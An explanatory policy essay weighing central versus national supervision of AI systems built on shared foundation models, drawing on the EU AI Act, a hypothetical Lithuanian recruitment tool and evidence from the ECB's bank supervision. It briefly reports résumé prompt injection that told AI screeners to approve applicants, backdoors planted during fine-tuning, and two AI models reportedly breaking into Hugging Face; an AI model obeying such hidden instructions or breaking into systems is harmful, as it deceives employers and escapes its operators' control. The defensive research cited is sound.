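# Central or national supervision of AI systems built on shared foundation models

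## Shared models, downstream systems and the two levels of supervision

A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, on which firms build many products and services. Firms in different countries often build on the same model, so a fault in it can appear in all their products at once, whether those products screen job applicants or answer an insurer's customers.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation amended in July 2026, the European Commission supervises the models and national authorities supervise most of the products. Since November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities have also shared supervision of the euro area's banks, through the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM). The SSM's twelve-year record bears on whether a central body, national authorities, or both should supervise AI systems that depend on a shared model, meaning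 a foundation model on which several independent firms rely.

### From the model to the job applicant

In a hypothetical case, a developer outside the EU trains a foundation model and sells access to it. A ten-person firm in Lithuania builds a recruitment tool on that model. Applicants type answers to a few questions, the model scores the answers, and the tool ranks the applicants. A hotel chain in Ireland buys the tool and invites the top twenty to interview.

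Under the AI Act, the developer of a foundation model is a provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. GPAI model is the legal term for a foundation model, one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many other systems. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but under the Commission's rule of thumb a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model is among the most capable, and its provider must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks,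 roughly those large enough to affect the whole EU market and able to spread through the firms that build on the model.

The Lithuanian firm is also a provider, but of a system rather than a model. A model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The firm has added the questions, the scoring instructions, the ranking and the screen that recruiters see. In legal terms, the firm is a downstream provider and its tool is a downstream system. The hotel chain is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in its work. If the chain had built the tool for itself, it would be both provider and deployer.

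The case is more complicated if the Lithuanian firm also fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains it further, say on a few thousand answers graded by experienced recruiters. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a separate group from model providers, deployers and the integrators who build a model into a product. The Commission considers a fine-tuner the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, and the indicator is that the further training used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than thirty times the amount at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose. A firm of ten people will not reach that threshold, so it can change how the model scores answers while the original developer remains the model's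 only provider under the law.

The Act classifies a tool of this kind as "high-risk", which gives its provider heavier duties, including risk management, record-keeping and designing the tool so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance includes an example nearly identical to the invented tool, a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and produces the ranking that decides who gets an interview. The Commission warns that a similar tool that ranks CVs could push women or men as a group, or disabled applicants, down the list or off it. These duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, moved their start for recruitment tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

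Suppose the model gives lower scores to answers whose phrasing suggests that the writer learned the language late. The Lithuanian firm never asked for this and may not have tested for it. The developer may never have thought about hotel recruitment, and the hotel chain sees only a ranked list. This is an inherited fault, meaning one that comes from the shared model rather than from the tool's own design or use. Other recruitment tools built on the same model may well have it too, and so may a program that grades essays. If the firm had instead told the model to mark down short answers, the fault would be the firm's own and would not affect anyone else's product, although the two kinds of fault can look the same from the outside.

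The Act puts special duties on model providers because of this dependence. The European Commission's *Recital 101* page explains that one model may underlie a range of downstream systems whose makers need to understand it, so providers must give those makers documentation of what the model can and cannot do. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, accepts that making one firm primarily responsible can be useful before release, since it avoids duplicate compliance work. After release, it argues, unforeseen harms are likely and responsibility is more diffuse, so rigid roles become a hindrance and every firm in the chain should have to share information. The invented fault fits that description fairly well, because none of the three firms has enough information to find the cause alone.

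### What supervisors do, and who they are

According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a national authority can demand the Lithuanian firm's documentation, data sets and source code. It must also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to think that a firm has broken the rules, including a rejected applicant. But the power to demand documents is of limited use to an authority that does not know there is a problem. In July 2026 the American developer OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for a Chinese business newspaper, recounts that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

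Under the July 2026 amendment, Commission officials inspecting the maker of an AI system within their remit may also enter its premises, examine and copy its books and data, question its staff, and seal rooms and records during the inspection. There may be little to see on the premises when the subject is a model, so the power to test the model itself is more useful. The Commission has had that power since 2 August 2026 and can require access to the model for testing.

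Supervisors who find a breach can fine the firm and order it to correct the breach. The maximum fine for providers of GPAI models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). As a last resort, supervisors can take the product off the market, which for an AI system can mean withdrawal or recall. Withdrawal stops further supply, so the Lithuanian firm could not sell the tool to new customers. Recall applies to copies already in use, so the hotel chain would have to return the tool, switch it off or lose access to it. Withdrawing or recalling this tool would not affect a rival tool with the same inherited fault.

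Which body holds these powers depends mainly on whether it is supervising a model or a system. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises GPAI models and is the only body that enforces the rules on them. It also supervises some systems, chiefly those from the same company as the underlying model. National market surveillance authorities check other AI systems on the market and enforce the Act against their providers and deployers. The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises and coordinates but does not give orders to firms. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, calls the arrangement a hybrid in which the national part dominates. In the invented case, the developer answers to the AI Office for its model, while the Lithuanian firm and the hotel chain answer to national authorities for the tool.

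Both levels of supervision still have limited capacity. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single contact point each, but by March 2026 the Commission's list held contact points for only eight of the 27, and three of those eight designations still awaited final adoption at home. The list is a rough measure, since a state may have chosen an authority without completing the notification. Denmark had not appointed its national supervisor by early August 2026, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The EU's legislators gave delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. At the central level, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a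 36-person team*.

### Why the euro area put the ECB in charge of bank supervision

Before the SSM, each euro-area state supervised its own banks, although the banks did business across borders. *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016), a report by the European Court of Auditors, describes how European banks took on too much risk with too little capital in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and how supervisors did not identify the weakness early enough to remedy it. When the losses came, trouble in one country spread quickly to others. An expert group had already told the Commission in 2009 that national supervisors' powers differed substantially between member states.

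The euro area had a further problem, which the auditors call a vicious circle between banks and states. A state borrowed to rescue its failing banks. As its debt grew, lenders charged both the state and its banks more, because a bank is hardly safer than the government that backs it. The state then cut spending, the economy slowed, and more borrowers stopped repaying their loans. That weakened the banks again, and the cycle could repeat with the state now poorer.

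In June 2012 European leaders announced a banking union to break this circle, with common supervision, a common procedure for winding up failing banks at the least cost to taxpayers, and harmonised guarantees for depositors. Supervision came first. The EU adopted the SSM's founding regulation in October 2013, and the ECB began supervising banks under it in November 2014. The SSM was meant to keep banks sound and to make supervision consistent across countries, so that a bank could no longer move its riskier business to wherever the rules were laxest. These aims explain why governments wanted a central supervisor, but they don't show whether one would have caught what the national supervisors missed.

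The SSM has two levels. The ECB directly supervises the "significant" banks, which qualify by size and a few other criteria, and the national banking supervisors, called national competent authorities (NCAs), supervise the "less significant" ones. In 2016 there were 129 significant banking groups, with more than €21 trillion in assets, and about 3,200 less significant banks. The ECB and the NCAs both have a role at each level. A joint supervisory team (JST) of ECB and NCA staff does the daily work on each significant bank, and the ECB's Governing Council adopts the resulting decisions on a proposal from the SSM's Supervisory Board. The NCA takes the decisions about a less significant bank, but the ECB oversees how the NCA supervises and may take over direct supervision of the bank whenever it thinks this necessary.

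So the ECB can follow a problem into a small bank that a national authority normally supervises. Supervision of the recruitment tool is divided differently, between the tool and the model underneath. The Lithuanian authority can inspect the tool, fine the firm and order it to repair its product. But if the low scores come from the model, the firm may only be able to work around them, and the authority cannot make the developer change the model. The AI Office can, but its staff evaluate models and may know little about how employers recruit, what discrimination in hiring looks like, or which applicants a hotel chain in Ireland has been turning away. National authorities do not necessarily know these things either. Lithuania's contact point is its communications regulator and Italy's is its cybersecurity agency, though a state may appoint other authorities for particular sectors.

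One important difference between a bank and a model is that a bank is a firm, while a model is a component of other firms' products. But the SSM's designers faced some of the same decisions as designers of AI supervision: which cases go to the centre, who staffs the work, what each level must tell the other, and who has the final say when they disagree. Before any of these questions arises for the recruitment tool, someone has to establish that the fault came from the model.

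## Finding which risks come from the shared model

Suppose the Lithuanian authority confirms that the recruitment tool gives low scores to people who learned the language late. To decide who should act, it needs to know where someone can correct the fault, which is not always where the fault arose. The correction may be to the model, the tool built on it, the hotel chain's use of the tool, or two of these.

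### Swapping the model and changing the system

In most cases, a tester can use two experiments to tell whether a risk comes from the shared model or the tool built on it. The first changes only the model, and the second keeps the model but changes the tool's questions, instructions or ranking.

| Does a new model alone remove the fault? | Does a change to the system alone remove it? | Where to correct it |
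|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model |
| No | Yes | The system |
| Yes | Yes | Either |
| No | No, but both changes together do | Model and system together |
| No | No, and both together do not either | Probably the use |

When either a new instruction in the Lithuanian tool or a repair to the model would work, the choice matters to other firms, because only the model repair can reach every other product that runs on the model.

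In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested the effect of swapping models by giving 14 language models the same instruction and 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real US jobs. The instruction was to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, one more common among Black Americans and the other among White Americans. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) chose the White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (2024) favoured the Black-sounding names by 3.01 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) showed no clear gap. Because the instruction was the same for every model, a firm using one of the biased models could have corrected the fault by changing supplier. A better instruction might also have worked, but Gao and colleagues did not vary it.

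A small firm would struggle to repeat this test. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in only 5.8% of pairs, favouring the White-sounding name 953 times and the other name 443 times. With 200 pairs, a firm could expect about twelve such cases, split perhaps eight to four, and chance alone often produces a split like that.

Language models in general are prone to obey instructions hidden in the text they read, so a job applicant might hide an instruction in a résumé telling the AI to approve the application. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested this with 210 résumés, 14 job roles and four models. Changing the tool to mark résumé text as evidence and state who could change the rules reduced the success rate of hidden instructions from about 96% to below 6%, although the effect varied between models. This is arguably an inherited fault that a downstream firm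 can largely correct. A firm can also add a fault through its own design choices. In the same study, when the models compared two résumés instead of scoring each one, the order of presentation affected which résumé won.

The same defence shows that a correction can require two changes. The tool must mark the résumé text, and the model must be trained to respect the marks. Neither change works without the other. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the general problem that a risk may come from the interaction of different suppliers' technologies, and may stay hidden until a customer starts using the product.

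Faults in how a tool is used are simpler. The hotel chain might select cooks with a tool designed for selecting receptionists, even though cooks' written answers hardly matter. Good cooks would then rank low whichever model the tool ran on, and the chain could correct this by hiring cooks another way.

The firms may disagree about what the experiments mean. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how a downstream firm can blame the model while the developer blames the way the firm integrated it. An update to the model can also introduce new errors into a product without the downstream firm's knowledge, so a tester should record which version of the model the product used. *SETA* (2026) points out that a component may visibly fail because an earlier one passed on a subtle error that no check caught.

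### What fine-tuning removes and adds

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it requires another comparison, between the tool running on the original model and on the fine-tuned one. A fault that appears with both is probably inherited from the original model. The firm's training added any fault that appears only with the fine-tuned model and removed any that appears only with the original.

Many faults in a shared model probably survive fine-tuning. Large models usually keep most of their original internal representations after fine-tuning, according to *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), and traces of the parent model fade over successive rounds but persist. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites earlier work which found that prompts designed to break an original model worked better on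 its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed to break unrelated models. Fine-tuning can also add faults. A firm that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model might receive one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. One way of detecting backdoors requires the original model for comparison.

Results from OpenAI's models suggest that further training can remove one fault and introduce its opposite. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. The researchers think changes in the later stages of training are a likely explanation. But OpenAI did that training itself, and the three models differ in many other ways, so the results are weak evidence of what a ten-person firm's fine-tuning would do. Castleman, Shen and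 colleagues (2026) also note, in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, that many organisations screen résumés with general-purpose models they have not adapted to the task.

### Whether systems on the same model fail together

Whether products built on one model really do fail together is an empirical question, and the evidence is more mixed than one might expect.

The best-known theoretical result, from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), concerns the quality of hiring. The paper models two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, including its mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

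A firm that hires second from the shared ranking gets the algorithm's second choice. With a separate ranking of equal accuracy, it would get its own first choice unless the other firm had already hired that person. Let π₁ and π₂ be the true values of the top two candidates on the separate ranking, and σ₁ the value of the candidate the other firm took. The average gain from a separate ranking is then

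E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)],

where the last factor is 1 if the two rankings have different people at the top and 0 if they have the same person. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this gain is positive for some natural ways of modelling imperfect rankings.

They prove that if this holds, and a firm does better when its rival chooses less accurately, there is an algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that both firms will choose even though it leaves them with worse hires on average. This happens because each firm ignores how its own better choice leaves fewer good candidates for its rival. A sufficiently accurate algorithm, however, improves hiring even if everyone uses it. Two tools built on one foundation model also may not produce the same ranking. In a related model of hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss and concludes that the risk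 to overall welfare does not seem grave.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether shared components make systems fail the same people. Its measure is the share of people whom every system failed, divided by the share expected if failures were independent. If three systems each fail 10% of people, the expected share is 0.1%, so an observed share of 0.5% gives a ratio of five. In experiments on credit and census data, systems trained on the same examples generally had a higher ratio than systems trained on different examples from the same source.

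Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. On photographs of celebrities, systems trained from scratch failed the same people more often than systems built on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Among the systems built on CLIP, those that fine-tuned it failed the same people less often than those that left it unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. The models are old and were tested on tasks such as detecting earrings, but the results are a reason not to assume that sharing a model always makes failures coincide.

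*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to 12,032 harder ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the easier set, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the harder set, they did so 42% of the time, where guessing would give 13%. A shared developer raised agreement on the harder set by about seven percentage points, and a shared base architecture raised it by about eight. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

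Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If twenty firms each picked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. If all twenty used one model and got the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been a poor fit.

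However, going without an interview is different from going without a job. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed whether firms use one algorithm or many. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because hiring follows directly from its ranking. This is an advantage of a shared component for a supervisor, provided someone looks for the fault.

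The figures from Kim and colleagues are also hard to interpret because two models can give the same wrong answer simply because the question is hard, even if they have nothing relevant in common. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two sets of questions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* and allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank substantially or even turned negative. But allowing for difficulty can also hide real similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the method treated the mistakes those models shared as evidence of hard questions, and the correlation disappeared. It returned once they added more varied models. They conclude that they cannot tell whether difficulty or similarity between the models is the right explanation.

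Forecasting errors are even harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions. Part of this correlation arises because the error measure subtracts the same outcome from each forecast. For example, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

Tests of computer programs are closer to the case of two firms building on one model with different instructions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, using three styles of instruction. The number of tests that both programs in a pair failed exceeded the number expected by chance by an average of 2.04 standard deviations. This excess was 0.36 higher for programs from the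 same model than for programs from different models, but only 0.03 higher for programs written under the same style of instruction than for those written under different styles. When five programs from more than one model voted on the answer, they achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would allow, compared with 24% when all five came from the same model.

A shared model seems to make failures coincide more often, and rewording the instructions does little to prevent this. Real products may differ from one another more than these programs did, because firms also add their own data, filters and human checks.

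Much of the overlap in failures does not depend on a shared model. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) compared 48 programs that AI coding tools from several companies wrote for the same missile-defence task. Out of a million test inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

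This affects the swap test, because if the Lithuanian firm tries only one other model and the low scores remain, it might wrongly blame its own tool when both models have the same weakness. It should try several models with different origins. Choosing models from different companies is not enough, because models trained on the outputs of the same "teacher" model can come to share weaknesses that tests of each model alone may miss, as Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*.

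### Why checks on single systems miss the danger

Suppose that N systems each fail in a given month with probability p, and that the correlation between any two of them is r. On average, Np systems fail. One system contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of that number, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds rp(1 − p). The total is

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

If 100 systems each have a 2% chance of failing in a given month, the average is two failures a month, whatever the correlation (r) between failures. If r is 0, the variance is 1.96 and the standard deviation is 1.4. If r is 0.3, the variance is 1.96 × 30.7, or about 60, and the standard deviation is about 7.8.

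A correlation of 0.3 could arise if a common cause decided the outcome for every system in 30% of months and the systems failed independently in the rest. In a month with a common cause, there is a 2% chance that all 100 fail; otherwise none do. All 100 would then fail together in about 0.6% of months, or roughly once every 14 years. If the systems were always independent, ten or more would fail in the same month only about once in 29,000 months.

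The 0.3 is an illustration, since the studies above do not measure monthly failures of commercial products. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the average of many AI traders' decisions. As the number of traders grows, the variance of that average falls towards r times the variance of a single trader, not to zero. In the paper's test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, this floor was about half the variance of a single model. The correlation rose with the models' general capability. Sharing a provider had no clear effect on it, but 21 pairs of models are too few to rule one out.

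A supervisor who checks each of the 100 systems separately would find a failure rate of about 2% every time, whether r is 0 or 0.3. The correlation can be detected only by comparing several systems on the same cases or over the same months. In the data-sharing experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, individual error rates were almost identical even when the number of people failed by every system differed considerably. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) identifies a related gap in current evaluations, which examine foundation models or finished applications but not how components interact.

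Correlated failures produce the same variance whether they come from a shared model or from cases that are hard for every model, but the remedies differ. Pooled incident reports could show that failures coincide, but not why. A supervisor could investigate the cause by testing many recruitment tools on the same invented applicants, then swapping the model in the tools that reject the same people.

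## When a central supervisor does better than national ones

A supervisor that knows where a fault can be corrected must still decide whether the correction is worth making. A national and a central supervisor may disagree because they count different losses. They may also differ in how likely they are to find the fault.

### Harm abroad, local knowledge and uniform standards

Suppose correcting the recruitment tool costs the Lithuanian firm €30,000 and prevents losses of €20,000 to applicants in Lithuania and €60,000 to applicants in other countries. The net gain is €50,000. But a national supervisor that counts only effects in Lithuania would not order the correction, because the cost exceeds the €20,000 benefit there. A central supervisor that counts all the effects would order it if it found the fault. If the probability of finding the fault is 0.4, the expected gain is €20,000.

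The result changes if the loss prevented at home is 35. The national supervisor now acts for domestic reasons alone, but applicants abroad also benefit. The correction is worth 65 overall, so a national supervisor that finds the fault with probability 0.8 produces an expected gain of 52, while the central supervisor, which still finds it with probability 0.4, produces 26.

A central supervisor does better when a correction is worth making overall but not for the home country alone. When both supervisors would act, the one more likely to find the fault does better. With these numbers, a designer who had to choose one supervisor for all tools should choose the central one if more than about 57% of faults were ones that only it would act on.

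The case for a central supervisor is stronger when national supervisors favour home firms. If the national supervisor counted the firm's cost as 40 instead of 30, perhaps because the firm employs local people or lobbies well, it would not act even to prevent a loss of 35 at home.

National supervisors could in principle solve the problem by bargaining. In the first case Lithuania loses 10 by acting and other countries gain 60, so if they paid Lithuania 25, both sides would be better off. Banking supervisors have found such bargaining difficult. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* (Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth, 2019) argues that national supervision of multinational banks suffers from coordination failures.

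A central supervisor may also impose one standard on countries with different conditions. Suppose a correction costs 30 in each of two countries but prevents a loss of 50 in one and 10 in the other. Ordering it in both produces a net gain of 20 in the first country and a net loss of 20 in the second. The supervisor could order it only in the first, but it would have to know which country that was and defend treating the two differently. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) notes that politics may make defending unequal treatment difficult.

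### Firms may hide more from a tougher supervisor

The argument so far assumes that the chance of finding a fault is fixed. In *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union*, Colliard (2017) lets that chance depend on how hard the bank tries to hide its problems.

In this model, a bank makes risky loans with money from home and foreign lenders. A supervisor whose inspection succeeds learns the probability p that the loans will be repaid, and can force the bank to liquidate them early for part of their value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has lent 100, including 80 from foreign lenders who charge 10% interest. Liquidation recovers 50, and 40 of that goes abroad. If the loans succeed, the total benefit is 120, with 88 going abroad. If they fail, nobody gets anything.

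The central supervisor liquidates when 120p is less than 50, or p is below about 42%. The local supervisor counts only the 10 that home lenders would recover in a liquidation and the 32 that would stay at home if the loans succeeded, so it liquidates only when 32p is less than 10, or p is below about 31%. Between those two thresholds, the local supervisor lets the bank take risks with foreign lenders' money. If all the lenders were domestic, the thresholds would be the same.

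The bank can spend money to raise d, the probability that an inspection fails. Let λ be the share of inspections that the central supervisor conducts, π₀ the bank's expected profit per unit of loans when an inspection fails, and π_C and π_L its expected profit after a successful central or local inspection. The bank raises d until the marginal cost of hiding, C′(d), equals the marginal benefit:

C′(d) = π₀ − λπ_C − (1 − λ)π_L.

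Since the central supervisor liquidates more often, π_C is no greater than π_L, so more central inspections give the bank more reason to hide. The central supervisor makes better decisions after a successful inspection, but fewer inspections succeed, so a mixture of central and local inspections can be best. Both supervisors in the model are equally good at inspecting, so this argument for local inspections is separate from the one based on local knowledge.

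In Colliard's model, the case for central supervision depends mainly on how much harm a bank could do across borders. Size is a poor guide because a larger bank increases both the benefits and the costs of centralising. Risk is ambiguous too, since a local supervisor will close a hopeless bank without being told. Colliard adds that foreigners lend more readily to a centrally supervised bank, which increases the potential harm abroad. A designer who looks only at today's cross-border lending may therefore leave too many banks with local supervisors.

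### Local staff may search less when the centre decides

Colliard assumes the central supervisor can do its own inspections. Carletti and colleagues study a system in which local staff collect the information and the centre decides what to do with it.

The recruitment example shows the danger. Suppose 80% of faults cause a home loss of 35 and 20% cause a home loss of 20, with a loss of 60 abroad in both cases. Correcting a fault of the first kind leaves the home country 5 better off, and correcting one of the second kind leaves it 10 worse off. If local staff decide, they correct only the first kind, and finding a fault is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 to them on average. If the centre decides, it corrects both kinds, and the average value to local staff of finding a fault falls to 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.

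In this example, finding a fault with probability e takes effort of 2.5e². If finding a fault is worth v to the staff, they maximise ve − 2.5e² by choosing e = v/5, so they find 80% of faults when they decide and 40% when the centre does. Before subtracting effort, the expected gain to all countries is 0.8 × 0.8 × 65 = 41.6 under local control and 0.4 × (0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 50) = 24.8 under central control. The gain is lower under central control because the centre hears of half as many faults, even though it makes the right decision about each one.

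Whether central control does better depends on how large the disagreement is and how often it arises. If the second kind of fault caused a home loss of 29 instead of 20, correcting it would leave the home country only 1 worse off. Local staff would then find 76% of faults under central control, and the expected gain would be about 48.5, more than under local control. If the loss stayed at 20 but the two kinds of fault were equally common, finding a fault under central control would have negative value for local staff, and they would not search.

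The model by Carletti and colleagues also includes how banks respond, which can reverse the effect on the local supervisor's effort. Tougher central standards lead some banks to stop complying and risk getting caught. The local supervisor also wants to stop the worst of these banks, so it has more reason to search. Local effort rises and banks become safer when the two supervisors' aims differ only slightly, but effort falls and banks can become riskier when their aims differ a lot.

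In one of the paper's numerical examples, the local supervisor sees intervention as about twice as costly as the centre does. Central supervision lowers the probability of discovering what a bank has invested in from 4.1% under local supervision to 1.5%, and it makes the banks' portfolios slightly riskier. With the same parameters, another possible outcome is that local staff make no effort, in which case the centre would do better to hand the whole decision back. When local staff make some effort, the centre still slightly prefers to keep control because its standards are tougher. The parameters are illustrative, so the example shows that the problem is possible, not how common it is.

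### State and federal examiners at the same American banks

Comparing banks under different supervisors is difficult because banks can sometimes choose their supervisor, and a weak bank may choose a lenient one. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using an American rule under which state and federal examiners take turns examining the same bank, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because the turns follow a set schedule, federal examiners should not systematically arrive when a bank is in worse condition.

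The study covers examinations from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate a bank from 1, the best, to 5, and only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination take part in the rotation. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating worsened under federal examiners and partly recovered under state ones. The gap between federal and state examiners was largest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

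Banks also reported more capital, more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners, but their lending grew at the same rate. There were some signs that banks adjusted their accounts before a federal visit, which loosely fits Colliard's argument about hiding.

Tougher examiners are not necessarily more accurate, but the evidence suggests that state examiners were missing or tolerating real problems. States with more lenient examiners, relative to federal ones, had more bank failures, and a wider gap in leniency at an individual bank predicted later distress there. A weak local economy might explain part of the link, however, since leniency increased with local unemployment.

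Unemployment was the strongest explanation for leniency that Agarwal and colleagues found. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work at a bank. These causes call for different remedies, because a larger budget would help an agency that lacks staff but would not make it care less about local jobs.

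### Banks that moved to the ECB

When the SSM started in 2014, some banks moved to ECB supervision and others stayed under national supervision. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, compared the two groups using 43 German banks, 29 of which moved. They looked at firms that borrowed from banks in both groups, so they could compare how banks under different supervisors assessed the same borrower at the same time.

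The main measure was the risk weight, which determines how much capital a bank must hold against a loan. With a 10% capital requirement, for example, a bank must hold €50,000 of capital against a €1 million loan with a risk weight of 50%. The banks in the study calculated risk weights with their own models, which supervisors had to approve. After the move, risk weights for the same borrower rose by 7.1 percentage points at ECB-supervised banks relative to the others. Losses on the loans did not change, so the ECB seems to have required more capital for the same risk.

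The move to central supervision also seems to have removed a bias in favour of larger banks. Before the move, larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks for the same borrower, although their loss rates were 0.6 points higher. Afterwards the difference in risk weights disappeared. German supervisors had not similarly favoured troubled banks, which suggests the leniency came more from the influence of large banks than from concern for the local economy. This is almost the opposite of the American explanation, so a designer cannot assume that national supervisors are lenient for the same reason everywhere.

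Haselmann and colleagues also found signs that the ECB knew less. They scored how well the banks' models ranked borrowers by risk, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at nationally supervised banks but fell from 0.63 to 0.61 at the larger banks supervised by the ECB. The spread of the larger banks' estimates of default risk also narrowed by 6% relative to the nationally supervised banks, as one would expect if the supervisor demanded caution without distinguishing well between borrowers. The fall in the score is weak evidence on its own, because it was small and the ECB-supervised banks' models still scored higher. The score is also only an indirect measure of what the supervisor knew, since it rates the banks' models.

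Tougher supervision of some banks also moved risk to others. When a firm borrowed from both kinds of bank, ECB-supervised banks cut their lending to it by about 10% relative to nationally supervised banks, and riskier borrowers shifted most to the nationally supervised banks. Firms that had relied on ECB-supervised banks got less credit, and their sales and employment suffered.

Studies of more countries agree that the ECB reduced risk-taking. *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2024) used loan records from 15 countries between 2012 and 2017 and found that once the ECB began supervising banks, they lent less to risky firms. *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers* (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026) studied euro-area banks from 2010 to 2021 and found that ECB supervision was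 associated with lower risk and with slower but steadier growth in lending. The steadying effect was strongest in countries whose national supervisors had been less strict or less able, so the gain from centralising depends on which national supervisor the central one replaces.

Baum and colleagues also found that nationally supervised banks lent more in countries where the ECB supervised a larger share of the banking system. They interpret this as a benefit of a more stable system. The German results suggest a less welcome explanation, that these banks were taking on the risky borrowers whom ECB-supervised banks had dropped.

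Other research supports keeping supervisors close to the firms. Baum and colleagues cite an American study in which banks became more likely to fail after their supervisor closed nearby field offices, and a Chinese one in which moving supervision from the national to the city level increased enforcement. But Colliard cites a study of German politicians who sat on the boards of failing banks. They were well placed to know the banks' condition but approved inefficient bailouts.

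### Which premises hold for AI

Tools built on one model clearly cause harm across borders when firms in many countries sell them. The Lithuanian firm pays for a correction, while many of the rejected applicants live elsewhere. The problem is smaller if the authority in the country where the harm occurs can act itself. An Irish authority with power over the tool would give full weight to the harm to Irish applicants. But it might ignore the Lithuanian firm's costs and order corrections that are not worth making.

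The cost of testing for faults creates a similar problem. If testing a shared model costs 30 and would save each of the 27 member states 5, no state gains by paying for the test alone, although together they would save 135. This is a reason for central testing, or at least shared funding, even if national authorities have no bias towards their own firms.

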